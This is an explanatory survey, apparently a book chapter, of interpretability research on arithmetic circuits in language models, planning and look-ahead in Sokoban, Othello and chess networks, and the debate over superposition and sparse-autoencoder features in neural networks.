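The researchers tested the helix by activation patching. They ran a model on a sum with the wrong first number, inserted the activations for the right one, and measured how much the score of the right answer rose. In GPT-J, the real activations raised it by up to 8.34. Activations calculated from the helix formula raised it by up to 7.21, compared with 3.09 for a polynomial with the same number of terms. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect. This control helps to rule out the possibility that the mapping itself supplies the answer, as it did in Sutter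 and colleagues' experiments.

The helix worked about as well for subtracting 23. For dividing by 5, multiplying by 1.5 and solving *x* − *a* = 0, a general-purpose summary of the activations worked better than the helix, so the models probably also use other information about numbers in those tasks.

Kantamneni and Tegmark traced addition through GPT-J's layers. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for the two numbers to the last position. Neurons in layers 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for the sum, and neurons in layers 19 to 27 convert that helix into scores for the possible answers. With all other neurons held at their average values, about 1% of the neurons were enough to complete 80% of the prompts. When they replaced the inputs to these neurons with fitted waves, the model kept roughly 75% of the performance it had with the real values. This is a stricter test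 than ablation because the model's answers depend on how accurately the waves describe those inputs.

Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that layers 14 to 18 combine the helices using the same trigonometric identities as the clock, but they could not isolate this step.

### 36 + 59 in Claude

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from their employer, Anthropic. To calculate 36 + 59, the model uses one path to estimate the rough size of the answer and another, in parallel, to work out the last digit. The last-digit path includes a kind of table entry that promotes answers ending in 5 when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9.

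The model combines the two paths to find the answer. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so an estimate is good enough if it is off by less than 5. If the correct sum is 95, a rough estimate of 92 leads to the right answer, but an estimate of 89 leads to 85 because that is the nearest number ending in 5. If this description is literally correct, many of the model's wrong answers should be off by exactly ten, which an outsider could check without seeing any neurons.

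The two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku resemble parts of the other accounts. Rules about the range of the result, and the line and largest circle of the helix, give the result's rough size. Rules about patterns and the circle with period 10 give its last digit. But Claude 3.5 Haiku is a different model, so the resemblance is not evidence that GPT-J or Llama has a table of last digits.

### Changing one digit of the answer

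If neurons carry separate rules for different digits, researchers should be able to change one digit of an answer on purpose. In *Fine-Grained Manipulation of Arithmetic Neurons*, Du, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tried this on addition in Llama3-8B. They first used activation patching to find the 320 most influential neurons. Ablating them reduced accuracy from 92% to 0.3%, whereas ablating 320 randomly chosen neurons had no effect.

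Next, they trained a simple classifier to read each digit of the answer from the activations of these neurons. It was right more than 90% of the time, and its weights showed which neurons mattered most for each digit. To change the model's answer to 120 + 16 from 136 to 137, they set the 50 most important neurons for "ends in 6" to zero and the 50 most important for "ends in 7" to their average activation on sums that end in 7.

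Edits of this kind produced the intended last digit in 81% of cases and the intended tens digit in 68%. They produced the intended hundreds digit in only 39% of cases, even with 100 neurons. Du and colleagues also used edits to correct 213 of 388 sums with a wrong last digit, although they had to know the right digit to do so.

The success rates for the last digit depend on which digit replaces which. For sums that originally end in 0, they were:

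| New last digit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 99% | 95% | 89% | 30% | 37% | 48% | 87% | 86% | 93% |

On a circle of the ten digits, 1 and 9 are next to 0, while 4, 5 and 6 are on the far side. The success rates follow this arrangement closely, which there would be no reason to expect if each digit had its own unrelated rule. Du and colleagues suggest that the helix may be responsible but leave the question open. Another possible reason is that an edit that turns 140 into 139 also changes the answer by only one.

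Using the same 60% threshold but only rules about the digits of the answer, they could label just 66 of the 320 neurons (21%), compared with 91% earlier. Part of the difference must come from the shorter list of rules. But the classifier could predict the digits well from all 320 neurons together, so many of the unlabelled ones probably carry some information about the digits without following a clear rule.

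### The same sum in symbols, words and code

A rule for the prompt "226 − 68 =" would be of limited use to an examiner if the model used different neurons for a word problem. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, gave three Llama models the same problems in symbols, in words and as Python code. Accuracy varied greatly with the form. For example, Llama3-8B got 75% of multiplications right in symbols, 97% in code and 65% in words.

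The researchers identified the most influential neurons for each of the three forms, then looked for neurons that all three shared. The overlap was greatest among the top 50 to 100 neurons in each layer. When the researchers kept only the shared neurons in the later layers, about 100 to 500 per layer, the model retained nearly all of its performance in addition and subtraction. Switching those neurons off destroyed that performance. Doing the same with randomly chosen neurons had neither effect.

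Naganna and colleagues then took problems that the model solved in one form but not in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. For addition and subtraction, this corrected more than 97% of the mistakes. They conclude that the model uses one circuit for all three forms, and that the circuit is in the wrong state when the model fails.

The first part of this conclusion is well supported. The second is harder to establish by copying activations, because these neurons produce the answer. Activations copied from a successful run may supply the right answer even if the original mistake occurred in an earlier layer, for instance in parsing the word problem.

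The neurons' labels were less stable than the neurons themselves. On average, only 31% of the shared neurons in Llama3-8B received exactly the same types of label in all three forms, with 54% for addition and 20% to 25% for the other operations. Partial agreement, which is possible because a neuron can have several labels, was much more common and well above chance. But an examiner who learned a neuron's rules from sums in symbols could not rely on finding all the same rules when the model reads code.

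### A bag of rules or an unfinished algorithm

Some of the disagreement between Nikankin and Kantamneni's teams is about how to describe the same neurons. Suppose a neuron has the following activation for a sum with the result *r*:

$$\max\left(0,\ \cos\frac{2\pi(r-5)}{10}-0.5\right)$$

The activation is 0.5 if *r* ends in 5, 0.31 if it ends in 4 or 6, and 0 otherwise. The labelling program would match this neuron to the rule "the result ends in 5", because it is most active on sums that end in 5. Kantamneni and Tegmark would describe it as a wave with a period of 10. Both descriptions are correct, but the wave description also predicts the weaker activation for results ending in 4 and 6.

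Some real neurons look like this. Nikankin and colleagues list the numbers that several neurons promote most. One addition neuron, labelled as responding to a 6 in the tens place, promotes 63, 163, 263, 363, 663 and 963, as well as 164, 364 and 464. These numbers repeat at intervals of 100, as they would if the neuron followed a wave with that period. Another neuron's top ten numbers are 250 to 259. A wave with a period of 100 cannot explain this by itself, because it would also promote numbers in the 150s and 350s, but it might if the neuron also used the number's position on the number line.

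The rules also do not fully explain how a model adds. "If the result ends in 8, promote numbers that end in 8" cannot be the first step, because the model must already have computed that the result ends in 8. Nearly four fifths of the labels that Naganna and colleagues assigned to the shared neurons for addition in symbols concern the result rather than the numbers in the problem. Rules about the size of the result are less of a problem, because a neuron that adds up weighted inputs can detect a large sum directly. The last digit is harder to detect because it returns to 0 after every 9.

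In the helix account, layers 14 to 18 of GPT-J perform this task, but Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the calculation there. Both accounts therefore leave out much the same step. The table of last digits in Claude 3.5 Haiku is one candidate for the missing step, since there are only 100 pairs of last digits to store.

Nikankin and colleagues have several reasons to regard the bag of heuristics as the procedure itself. Nothing in training requires a model to learn a tidy algorithm, and a method that works on most sums may be good enough. The heuristics also cover all four arithmetic operations, while the evidence for the helix is strongest for addition and subtraction. The models' mistakes do not settle the question, because a model that carries out an algorithm with noisy activations would sometimes get sums wrong too.

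For addition, the evidence favours an algorithm that researchers have only partly recovered. Nine values can replace most of the information GPT-J uses about a number, fitted waves can reproduce much of what its neurons compute, and edits to the last digit succeed or fail roughly as a circular representation of digits would suggest. Researchers have also mistaken order for disorder before, in networks that multiply modulo a prime. But for multiplication and division in language models, no comparable account has replaced the bag of heuristics. Researchers could compare the accounts more directly by using each to predict the model's answers to new problems, including its specific wrong answers.

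### Asking the model how it adds

A model's own explanation of how it adds can be wrong, so asking it does not replace this work. When researchers at Anthropic asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, writing down the 5 and carrying the 1. Their tracing had shown that it instead estimated the sum roughly and worked out the last digit separately. The explanation probably differs from the method because Claude learned to explain addition from people's written explanations, but learned to add by being trained to predict the answers.

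The answer Claude gave passes the naming test better than any other description in this section, since a child can follow it. It also predicts the right answer to every sum. It fails as a description of the two paths that the researchers found. In a different language model, Sutter, Yao and colleagues had found activations that seemed to represent the carried 1, but ablating them hardly affected its addition. (If a model writes out the columns before it answers, the carried digit is part of the text it reads, so the school method may then be the one it uses.)

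To find out whether models can ever describe their own procedures, one needs a case in which the right description is known and the model cannot have read it anywhere. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, created such cases with two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They invented 100 characters who each had to make one kind of choice. Macbeth, for example, had to choose between flats that differed in five ways, such as floor area and ceiling height. For each character, they drew five random weights between −100 and 100. The character always chose the option with the higher total

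$$\sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i x_i$$

where $x_i$ is the option's value for feature *i*, converted to a common scale, and $w_i$ is its weight. Suppose that Macbeth gives ceiling height a weight of 60 and floor area a weight of −20, and that the other three features are equal. A flat with values of 0.9 and 0.5 scores 54 − 10 = 44, and one with 0.4 and 0.1 scores 24 − 2 = 22, so he takes the first. Because the weights were random, a character was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones, and common sense was no guide.

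The researchers trained each model on 50 choices by each character, without showing it the weights. They then gave it new choices and estimated from its answers which weights it was using. These were close to the intended weights, with correlations of 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. In separate conversations, they asked the model how heavily it weighted each feature without asking it to make any choices, so that it could not work out the weights from its own answers.

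| Correlation between stated weights and those in use | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, without training on the choices | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After training on the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training on correct statements about other characters | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The first row rules out lucky guesses based on what people generally prefer. The second shows that the models could describe, with moderate accuracy, preferences that nobody had put into words for them. For comparison, the highest correlation Plunkett and colleagues cite from human studies is about 0.80.

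The further training also helped with 100 new characters, for whom the models had to rely on preferences they already had. The correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 in GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 in GPT-4o-mini. The benefit therefore extended to preferences that had not been trained in by the researchers, but the researchers did not test any other kind of procedure.

Plunkett and colleagues do not claim that the models introspect. Training on the choices may have separately changed how the models choose and what they say about their choices, with no connection between the two when the models are asked. If so, the choices might later change while the statements stayed the same, and an auditor who relied on the statements would be misled.

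Stating weights also differs from stating steps. The researchers estimated the weights from the model's choices, so a correct statement predicts those choices but does not reveal how the model's neurons produce them. By that standard, Claude's account of addition would do well, because carrying the 1 also gives 95. Its outputs could show that this account is wrong only where it gets sums wrong. An answer of 85 would fit either method, since someone who forgets to carry gets it too. But forgetting to carry cannot cause an error in 31 + 42, where there is nothing to carry, while a model that combines a rough estimate with a last digit could answer 63 or 83.

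## Sokoban, Othello and chess: search procedures inside game-playing networks

Addition takes much the same steps whatever the numbers are, but whether a move in a game is good can depend on what happens ten moves later. Programs since the Logic Theorist have handled this by searching through possible continuations. Some networks play games well without being given a search procedure, and researchers have looked inside them to find out whether training produced one or only a large stock of local rules.

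### Plans in a Sokoban network

In Sokoban, a player walks around a walled grid and has to push four boxes onto four targets. The player can push boxes but not pull them, so pushing one box into a corner can make the level unsolvable.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained a network to play Sokoban by reinforcement learning. The network tried out moves, and training strengthened those that led to rewards. The training was model-free, meaning nobody gave the network a simulator for working out the consequences of a move. Networks of this design nevertheless behave as if they plan. For example, they solve more levels when given extra computing time before the first move. Bush and colleagues wanted to know whether their network really planned or had learned complicated heuristics that only looked like planning.

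The network has three layers and runs through them three times before each move. Each layer has 32 channels. A channel is a grid with one activation for every square of the board, so each layer holds 32 activations per square.

Bush and colleagues guessed that the network might store two facts about each square: the direction from which the player will next step onto it, and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Each can be up, down, left, right or never. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read these facts from a square's 32 activations. The probes did far better than classifiers that saw only the board, so the network itself must do most of the predicting. The probes' answers, drawn as arrows on the board, usually form connected routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the player stand still for five moves, the arrows came to match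 its later moves more closely.

To check that the network acts on these arrows, the team built 200 levels in which the player can take a short or a long route to the boxes, and another 200 in which a box can take a short or a long route to its target. Left alone, the network chooses the short route. To change the plan at a square, the researchers added the probe's weights for the answer they wanted, $w$, to the square's activations, $g$:

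$$g'=g+w$$

The researchers added "never" along the short route and a direction at the start of the long one. The network then solved the level by sending the player the long way in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on which layer they changed. It pushed the box the long way in 56% to 81% of cases. With random weights of similar size, the rates were 28% to 34% for the player and 4% to 32% for the box. Damage to the network would not explain this result, because the network still solved the level and took the detour the researchers had chosen.

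### How routes grow and die out

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) analyzed a separately trained network of the same design. They inspected all 96 channels and found that 59 hold parts of the plan directly, so it can be read without a probe. In a "box right" channel, for instance, a high activation on a square means that a box there will move right. Some channels cover roughly the next ten moves and others the moves after that, which lets the network plan for two boxes to cross the same square at different times. Erasing what the 59 channels had stored from earlier moves reduced the network's success rate by 58%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels.

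The network builds its routes with kernels, small grids of weights that it applies at every square, so each new activation depends on nearby squares. Some kernels start short pieces of route next to boxes and targets. Others extend each piece square by square, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. A simplified corridor illustrates this, with an arrow marking a high activation in the "box right" channel.

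| Step | 1 (box) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 (target) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | → | | | | → | |
| 1 | → | → | | → | → | |
| 2 | → | → | → | → | → | |

The two pieces meet after two steps, whereas a route that grew only from the box would need four.

The network turns corners using kernels that pass activation from one direction's channel to another's. These have smaller weights, so a route normally continues straight until something blocks it. Walls and other obstacles add negative activation to the channels, which stops the route from extending.

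Negative activation also removes bad branches. In one level that Taufeeque and colleagues examined, a route growing backward from the target came to a fork. One branch went straight up, turned right at a wall and ran into a second wall. Negative activation at the second wall spread back along this branch and weakened it, and the other branch grew until it met the route from the box. When the researchers made the activation at the second wall positive, the network drew a route straight through the wall. They repeated the experiment on cases from 512 levels, and the change preserved the branch in 85% of cases in the channels for distant moves, but in only 49% in the channels for the next few moves, where negative activations also have other functions.

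When a box can take either of two routes, the channels for different directions reduce each other's activation on the square where the routes split, and the strongest soon suppresses the rest. When the researchers ablated the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, both routes stayed active. This winner-takes-all mechanism appeared within the first 1% of training.

### Where the match with textbook search fails

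Both teams compare the procedure to bidirectional search. The textbook version keeps two sets of positions, those reachable from the start and those from which the goal is reachable, and extends both until they share a position.

| | Textbook bidirectional search | The Sokoban network |
|---|---|---|
| What it stores | whole positions, with the player and every box | directions for single squares |
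| How it finds the next step | the rules of the game | extension kernels, with negative activation at obstacles |
| What it extends | one position at a time, often the most promising | many routes at once, straight ahead where possible |
| What happens at a dead end | it takes another position from the collection | the route weakens back to the fork |
| What it chooses | usually the cheapest route | the route with the strongest activation |

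A textbook position includes all four boxes, so a route through these positions fixes the order in which to push them, whereas the network's arrows do not. Taufeeque and colleagues saw the network push one box part of the way, work on a second and return to the first, but their description does not explain when it switches.

The network usually chooses shorter routes because they connect sooner, not because it compares their lengths. To separate the effect of length from that of connection time, the researchers started the network with two unfinished routes for the same box, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of the target. The network chose the long route because that route's activation was stronger when it reached the target. When the long route was missing three squares and the short one two, the network chose the short one.

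Textbook search works on a board of any size, given enough time and memory. But this network was trained on 10 by 10 boards, and on larger ones the activation fades along the route. It could solve a zigzag maze only up to 15 by 15 squares. After Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that extend and maintain routes by 1.2, it solved the maze at sizes up to 25 by 25. Few descriptions of trained networks have been good enough to make such a repair possible.

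A person could follow the procedure by hand, so it passes the naming test, although they would need the network's weights to choose between two closely matched routes. The procedure does not fully describe the network, because the researchers could not label 21 of the 96 channels, and moving the player by one square sometimes makes the network choose a different route for no apparent reason. The evidence is weakest on prediction. The channels predict the player's moves well, but reading them requires running the network, so their accuracy does not test the written procedure.

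The two teams studied separately trained networks and reached compatible accounts of them, but the teams share an author, and the second knew the first's results. Taufeeque and colleagues also found the same kinds of channels and kernels in four more networks.

*Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026) provides a more independent check. Du and Chung gave six language-model agents without web access a trained Sokoban network and asked whether it forms plans. They divided Bush and colleagues' 2025 paper into 11 findings, and the agents' reports contained 8.33 of these on average. The agents missed the finding that the network searches from both ends. Other AI research systems found only 6% to 19% of the 11, apparently because they had chosen unsuitable things to probe for at the start. The figure of 8.33 is probably generous, because Chung is an author of both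 papers and the language models' training data may have included the 2025 paper.

### A board that nobody showed to the network

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's own discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT, a transformer with 25 million weights, to predict a legal next move. They trained it on lists of random legal moves, without giving it the board or the rules. Its predictions are legal more than 99% of the time.

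This task requires no search, because any legal move will do, but the network still has to keep track of the discs. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) recounts how researchers looked for the board in the network's activations. Li's team first tried to read whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes, which use weighted sums of activations, got more than 20% of squares wrong, while more flexible probes got between 1.7% and 4.6% wrong in the deeper layers. Other researchers then noticed that the network stores whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. With the labels changed to "mine", "yours" and "empty", linear probes were right more than 99% of the time, and editing the activations to change a disc's owner changed which moves the network predicted.

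The network seems to work out the board with many local rules. One neuron follows this one:

> If a disc has just landed on A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, count B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's.

This is right when the new disc traps a line of discs along its row. But the neuron's activity does not depend on the discs' colours, so it is also active in some positions where B4 or C4 has not changed hands, and later layers have to correct the mistake. The rule also applies only to these squares, whereas a programmer would write one rule for trapped discs and use it for the whole board.

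Other neurons detect a pattern, such as a certain diagonal, that makes a move on one square legal. Singh and colleagues looked for such rules automatically by fitting a decision tree to every neuron, with up to four questions about the squares, the latest move and the discs that move turned over. In layer 5, the trees accounted for more than 70% of the variation in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons.

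They then replaced the well-described neurons throughout whole layers with the outputs of their trees. The network still predicted legal moves accurately, whereas ablating the same neurons sharply reduced its accuracy. No one has yet run this test on the bag of heuristics for arithmetic.

In a narrower experiment, the researchers picked two patterns for each playable square that make a move there legal, and ablated the neurons for one of them. They left out the squares near the centre, where the rules overlap more. The move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of positions with the ablated pattern, compared with 0.76% of positions with the other pattern. The neurons therefore do what their rules describe. But in about two thirds of the positions with the ablated pattern, the move kept more than a tenth of its original probability, so something else in the network must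 support it too. Singh and colleagues mention one mechanism that their trees cannot capture, the circuits that carry changes of ownership from move to move.

Local rules might also explain the network's rare mistakes. Its top choice is illegal about once in 10,000 moves, while a short program for Othello would never choose an illegal move. Rules that are each usually right could together produce a wrong answer in an unusual position. This is a plausible guess, and confirming it would require tracing particular illegal moves to particular rules.

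*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) suggests another limit, using models that also make legal Othello moves nearly 100% of the time. After further training on small sets of examples from new tasks, the models gave answers that did not follow the state of the board. So a probe that finds a board in a network is good evidence about how the network predicts moves, but a poor guide to how it will learn other tasks.

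### Looking ahead in chess

The chess program Leela Chess Zero normally combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. The network can also play at grandmaster level by itself, choosing each move in a single pass. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), asked whether the network alone considers future moves.

They chose tactical puzzles that the network solves, that have one clearly best line of play, and that are hard to judge without thinking ahead. In such a puzzle, White might have to give up a knight on g6 so that a rook can give mate on h4. A network that looks ahead would need to use the empty square h4, which might have no special use in a network that relied only on the position's appearance.

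The network is a transformer that processes the 64 squares as a language model processes 64 words, so researchers can alter its activations for one square at a time. Activation patching showed that the activations for squares where pieces land later in the best line have an unusually large effect on the choice of the first move. Attention also carries information from the squares of later moves to those of earlier ones, and ablating a single such connection considerably lowered the odds of the right move. A probe predicted the best move two turns ahead from the network's activations with 92% accuracy.

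These results pass the intervention test, but they do not describe a procedure. Jenner and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot describe the algorithm and that they followed only one line of play in each puzzle. Someone told only that "the network looks ahead" would have no steps to follow. The finding also covers only tactical positions selected for the study, and in ordinary positions the network may rely mostly on simple heuristics.

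Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, later found traces of moves up to seven ahead, and evidence that the network considers several lines of play. The way it looks ahead varied greatly from position to position, so a single short rule is less likely to describe it.

Knowing that a network looks ahead may not be enough to predict its move, either. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the 2024 experiments on "forgotten" puzzles, where the network no longer favors the right move by the end of its computation. The paper concludes, in its subtitle, that learned priors (general preferences for certain kinds of move) override look-ahead. An examiner would have to describe both the look-ahead and the preferences, and find out when each prevails.

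Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, came closer to naming the network's parts. They rewrote the activations in Leela's network as combinations of a few items, called features, from a large learned dictionary. They guessed what some features stand for, turned each guess into a rule that a computer can check, and compared the rule with the feature.

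| Rule written for the feature | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| An opponent's knight stands here | 100% | 100% |
| A pawn of one's own can capture a piece here | 97.0% | 86.6% |
| One's own queen or rook can give check from here | 64.5% | 75.2% |
| The opponent's queen threatens mate in one here | 67.0% | 10.0% |

Precision is the share of the feature's activations where the rule holds, and recall is the share of squares satisfying the rule where the feature is active. Rules about single pieces match almost perfectly. The rule about the mating queen has low recall, so an auditor who watched only this feature would miss most of the threats. Lin and colleagues attribute such cases to one idea being split across several features.

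They also traced an error in a position where White can mate at once by taking the pawn on h7 with the queen. Leela's network gives this move a probability of 28.8%, but gives a pawn capture on g7 35.8%. The researchers followed the features behind each candidate move and found largely separate, parallel pathways. Features concerned with White's pawn on g2 appeared to give too much weight to defence, which favoured the more cautious capture. This explanation is the sort the prediction test requires, because it accounts for a wrong move. However, it covers only one position, and nobody can yet use it to predict in which other positions the network will miss a mate.

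### Chess concepts without names

The work on Leela required people to describe in words what the network does. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried to pass on a network's knowledge without such a description. They studied AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without human games. Like the full version of Leela, it combines a network with a hand-written search algorithm.

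The team represented a concept as a direction in the network's activations. To find one, they compared the line of play AlphaZero chose in a position with a worse line its search had considered. They looked for a direction that used as few activations as possible and gave positions in the chosen line higher scores than those in the worse line. The direction is a list of weights, and the positions with the highest scores serve as the concept's examples, or prototypes.

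Most directions found in this way would be useless to a person, so the team first tried to teach each one to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero. They trained this version on some of the prototypes and counted the concept as teachable if it then chose AlphaZero's moves more often in prototypes it had not seen. They also filtered out concepts that human games already contain.

Four top grandmasters then took part in a study. They tried to solve a set of prototype positions, saw AlphaZero's moves for them, and afterwards tried new positions based on the same concepts. All four improved. The sample was small, and some of the improvement could be due to practice with unusual puzzles, although these players had already spent years practising.

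Strictly, these concepts fail the naming test. The list of weights is a condition in code that anyone with AlphaZero's network could use to score a position, but it does not include an action, and no grandmaster could apply it at the board. The grandmasters still learned something they could use. Chess players have always acquired much of their skill from examples, and a trainer may know that a move is right long before being able to put it into words.

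This is enough for teaching but not for an audit, because each grandmaster may have drawn a different rule from the same examples and still solved the new positions.

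## The cat-and-car neuron: naming the parts of large networks

Lin and colleagues described Leela's chess network using features from a learned dictionary instead of reading its neurons directly. Researchers had adopted these dictionaries because many neurons seemed to have several unrelated meanings. The best-known example was a neuron in an image classifier that responded to both cats and cars. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who helped make that neuron famous, argued that he and his colleagues had misread it and that most neurons are readable.

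### Neuron 4e:55

InceptionV1 is an image classifier that Google researchers built in 2014. Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI studied its neurons one at a time and published their findings in a 2020 essay, *Zoom In*. Some neurons had clear jobs, such as detecting curves, but neuron 4e:55 (number 55 in a layer called 4e) responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Zoom In* presented it as an example of a polysemantic neuron, meaning one that responds to several unrelated things.

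Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), recalls that he and Olah also found a circuit that suggested where such mixtures come from. A signal for cars seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. They concluded that the network was storing the car signal in the dog neurons, and that later neurons would read it out. This circuit was the original example of superposition.

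### More concepts than neurons

Superposition would let a network store more concepts than it has neurons. Suppose a layer has four neurons, A to D, and each concept activates two of them:

| Concept | Cat | Car | Bread | Chair | Rain | Chess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | A, B | A, C | A, D | B, C | B, D | C, D |

If each concept is represented by a pair of neurons, four neurons can represent six concepts, and 1,000 neurons would have 499,500 pairs. But a researcher who looks at only one of the four neurons might see it respond to cats, cars and bread.

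A later layer could detect a concept by averaging the activations of its two neurons:

| Picture | A, B, C, D | Cat | Car | Bread | Chair | Rain | Chess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cat | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A cat and a chessboard | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

For the first picture, "cat" has the highest score. The scores of 0.5 are interference, which the network can remove by ignoring anything below 0.75. For the second picture, all six concepts score 1, and the activations don't show which two are present. The scheme therefore works only if most concepts are absent most of the time. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, a blog post for general readers, gives an example of five concepts in two neurons, where "dog" and "heart" together can look like "apple".

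### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that tries to undo this mixing. It converts a layer's activations $x$ into a long list of numbers $f$, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the activations from the list. In a standard version,

$$f=\max(0,\ W_e x+b),\qquad \hat{x}=W_d f$$

and training makes the following total as small as possible:

$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i$$

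The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations $\hat{x}$. The second penalises using many items from the list, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of this penalty. Researchers call each item a feature.

In the example, an ideal autoencoder would learn six features, one for each concept. For the activations 1, 1, 0, 0, only the cat feature would be active. For 1, 1, 1, 1, the cat and chess features could be active, but car and rain would reproduce the same activations with the same number of features, and so would bread and chair.

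In 2023 Anthropic tried the method on a small language model with one layer of 512 neurons. The neurons were hard to interpret. One responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. But many of the features seemed to have one clear meaning, such as God. Anthropic then built much larger dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. By 2025, Marks, Rager and colleagues were tracing circuits made of features, because they considered circuits made of neurons or attention heads too hard to interpret for many purposes.

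### Problems with the dictionaries

The method was disappointing on larger models. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a blog post from September 2026, says that teams studying the same model in 2024 and 2025 reported different dictionaries. Features were also vaguer than their labels. A feature labelled "God" might respond to any awe-inspiring text, or to text with no apparent connection to religion.

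The dictionary of features that an autoencoder learns depends partly on chance. In 2025 Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders with 131,000 features on the same layer of Llama 3 8B, using the same data. The autoencoders differed only in their random starting weights, yet they shared just 30% of their features. Two auditors who followed identical instructions would therefore fail the agreement test even before they had to make any judgements.

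The features found also depend on the size of the dictionary. A small dictionary for Anthropic's 512-neuron model had one feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. A larger dictionary had three: one responded mainly to the letters, one to the digits, and one to data that encodes ordinary text. Patrick Leask, Bart Bussmann and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the features of a first one, and it broke a feature for Einstein into features for scientists, Germany and famous people. If features can keep splitting, it is hard to say which size of dictionary gives the model's own units.

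An autoencoder also leaves part of the activations unexplained. To find out how much that part matters, researchers replace a layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and run the rest of the model. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* estimates that the model then usually predicts text no better than one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Bushnaq thinks many people overlook this because papers report the damage on a linear scale, where a rise in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 looks no worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0, though it undoes far more training. Tracing circuits requires inserting autoencoders at several layers, which can do further damage.

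Features did not do well in practical tests either. In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, used them to detect harmful requests to a chatbot. Simple linear probes trained on the raw activations did almost perfectly, even on new kinds of request, while probes that used autoencoder features did worse. The team then moved much of its effort elsewhere. Subhash Kantamneni, who had worked on the number helix, compared the two approaches with his colleagues on 113 labelled datasets and found no consistent benefit from adding autoencoders.

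Other researchers trained autoencoders on language models with random weights and found that the usual summary scores often cannot show whether features reflect anything the model has learned. Sutter and colleagues found the same problem with flexible mappings.

### A V shape

Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, published his essay on 15 October 2026. He had opened the familiar grid of cat and car pictures and, for once, spent a few seconds asking what single thing the neuron might detect. He saw a V shape, which appears in both a cat's pointed face and a car seen from the front at an angle.

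Several of this reading's predictions about other pictures hold. The neuron also responds to fox faces, V-shaped flames, the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and round shapes inhibit it. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that it does not respond to a snail's shell or a Dobermann's face. The Dobermann result suggests that the label should be more precise, because some people would call that dog's narrow muzzle and upright ears pointed. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which have the V shape in common.

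Cammarata says InceptionV1 has more than a hundred neurons that each detect a pose that cars, dogs and other objects can share. He also rejects his earlier view that the network was storing the car in the circuit that combines it with dogs, because no later neuron recovers the car from that combination. He knows of no other published circuit with the right form.

### How related meanings come to share a neuron

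Cammarata trained improved versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller networks covered broader categories, so that one neuron responded to many kinds of car, while larger networks had separate neurons for specific cars. This differs from what we would expect if networks packed concepts together to save space, because the combinations would then be arbitrary and smaller networks would need more of them.

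He blames the original network's confusing last layer on its design. In 2020 he and his colleagues could interpret almost none of the neurons in that layer. In a network with newer design features but the same size and training data, he considers 99% to 100% of the last-layer neurons easy to interpret. For image classifiers, this is a serious argument against superposition as the main reason the neurons were hard to interpret.

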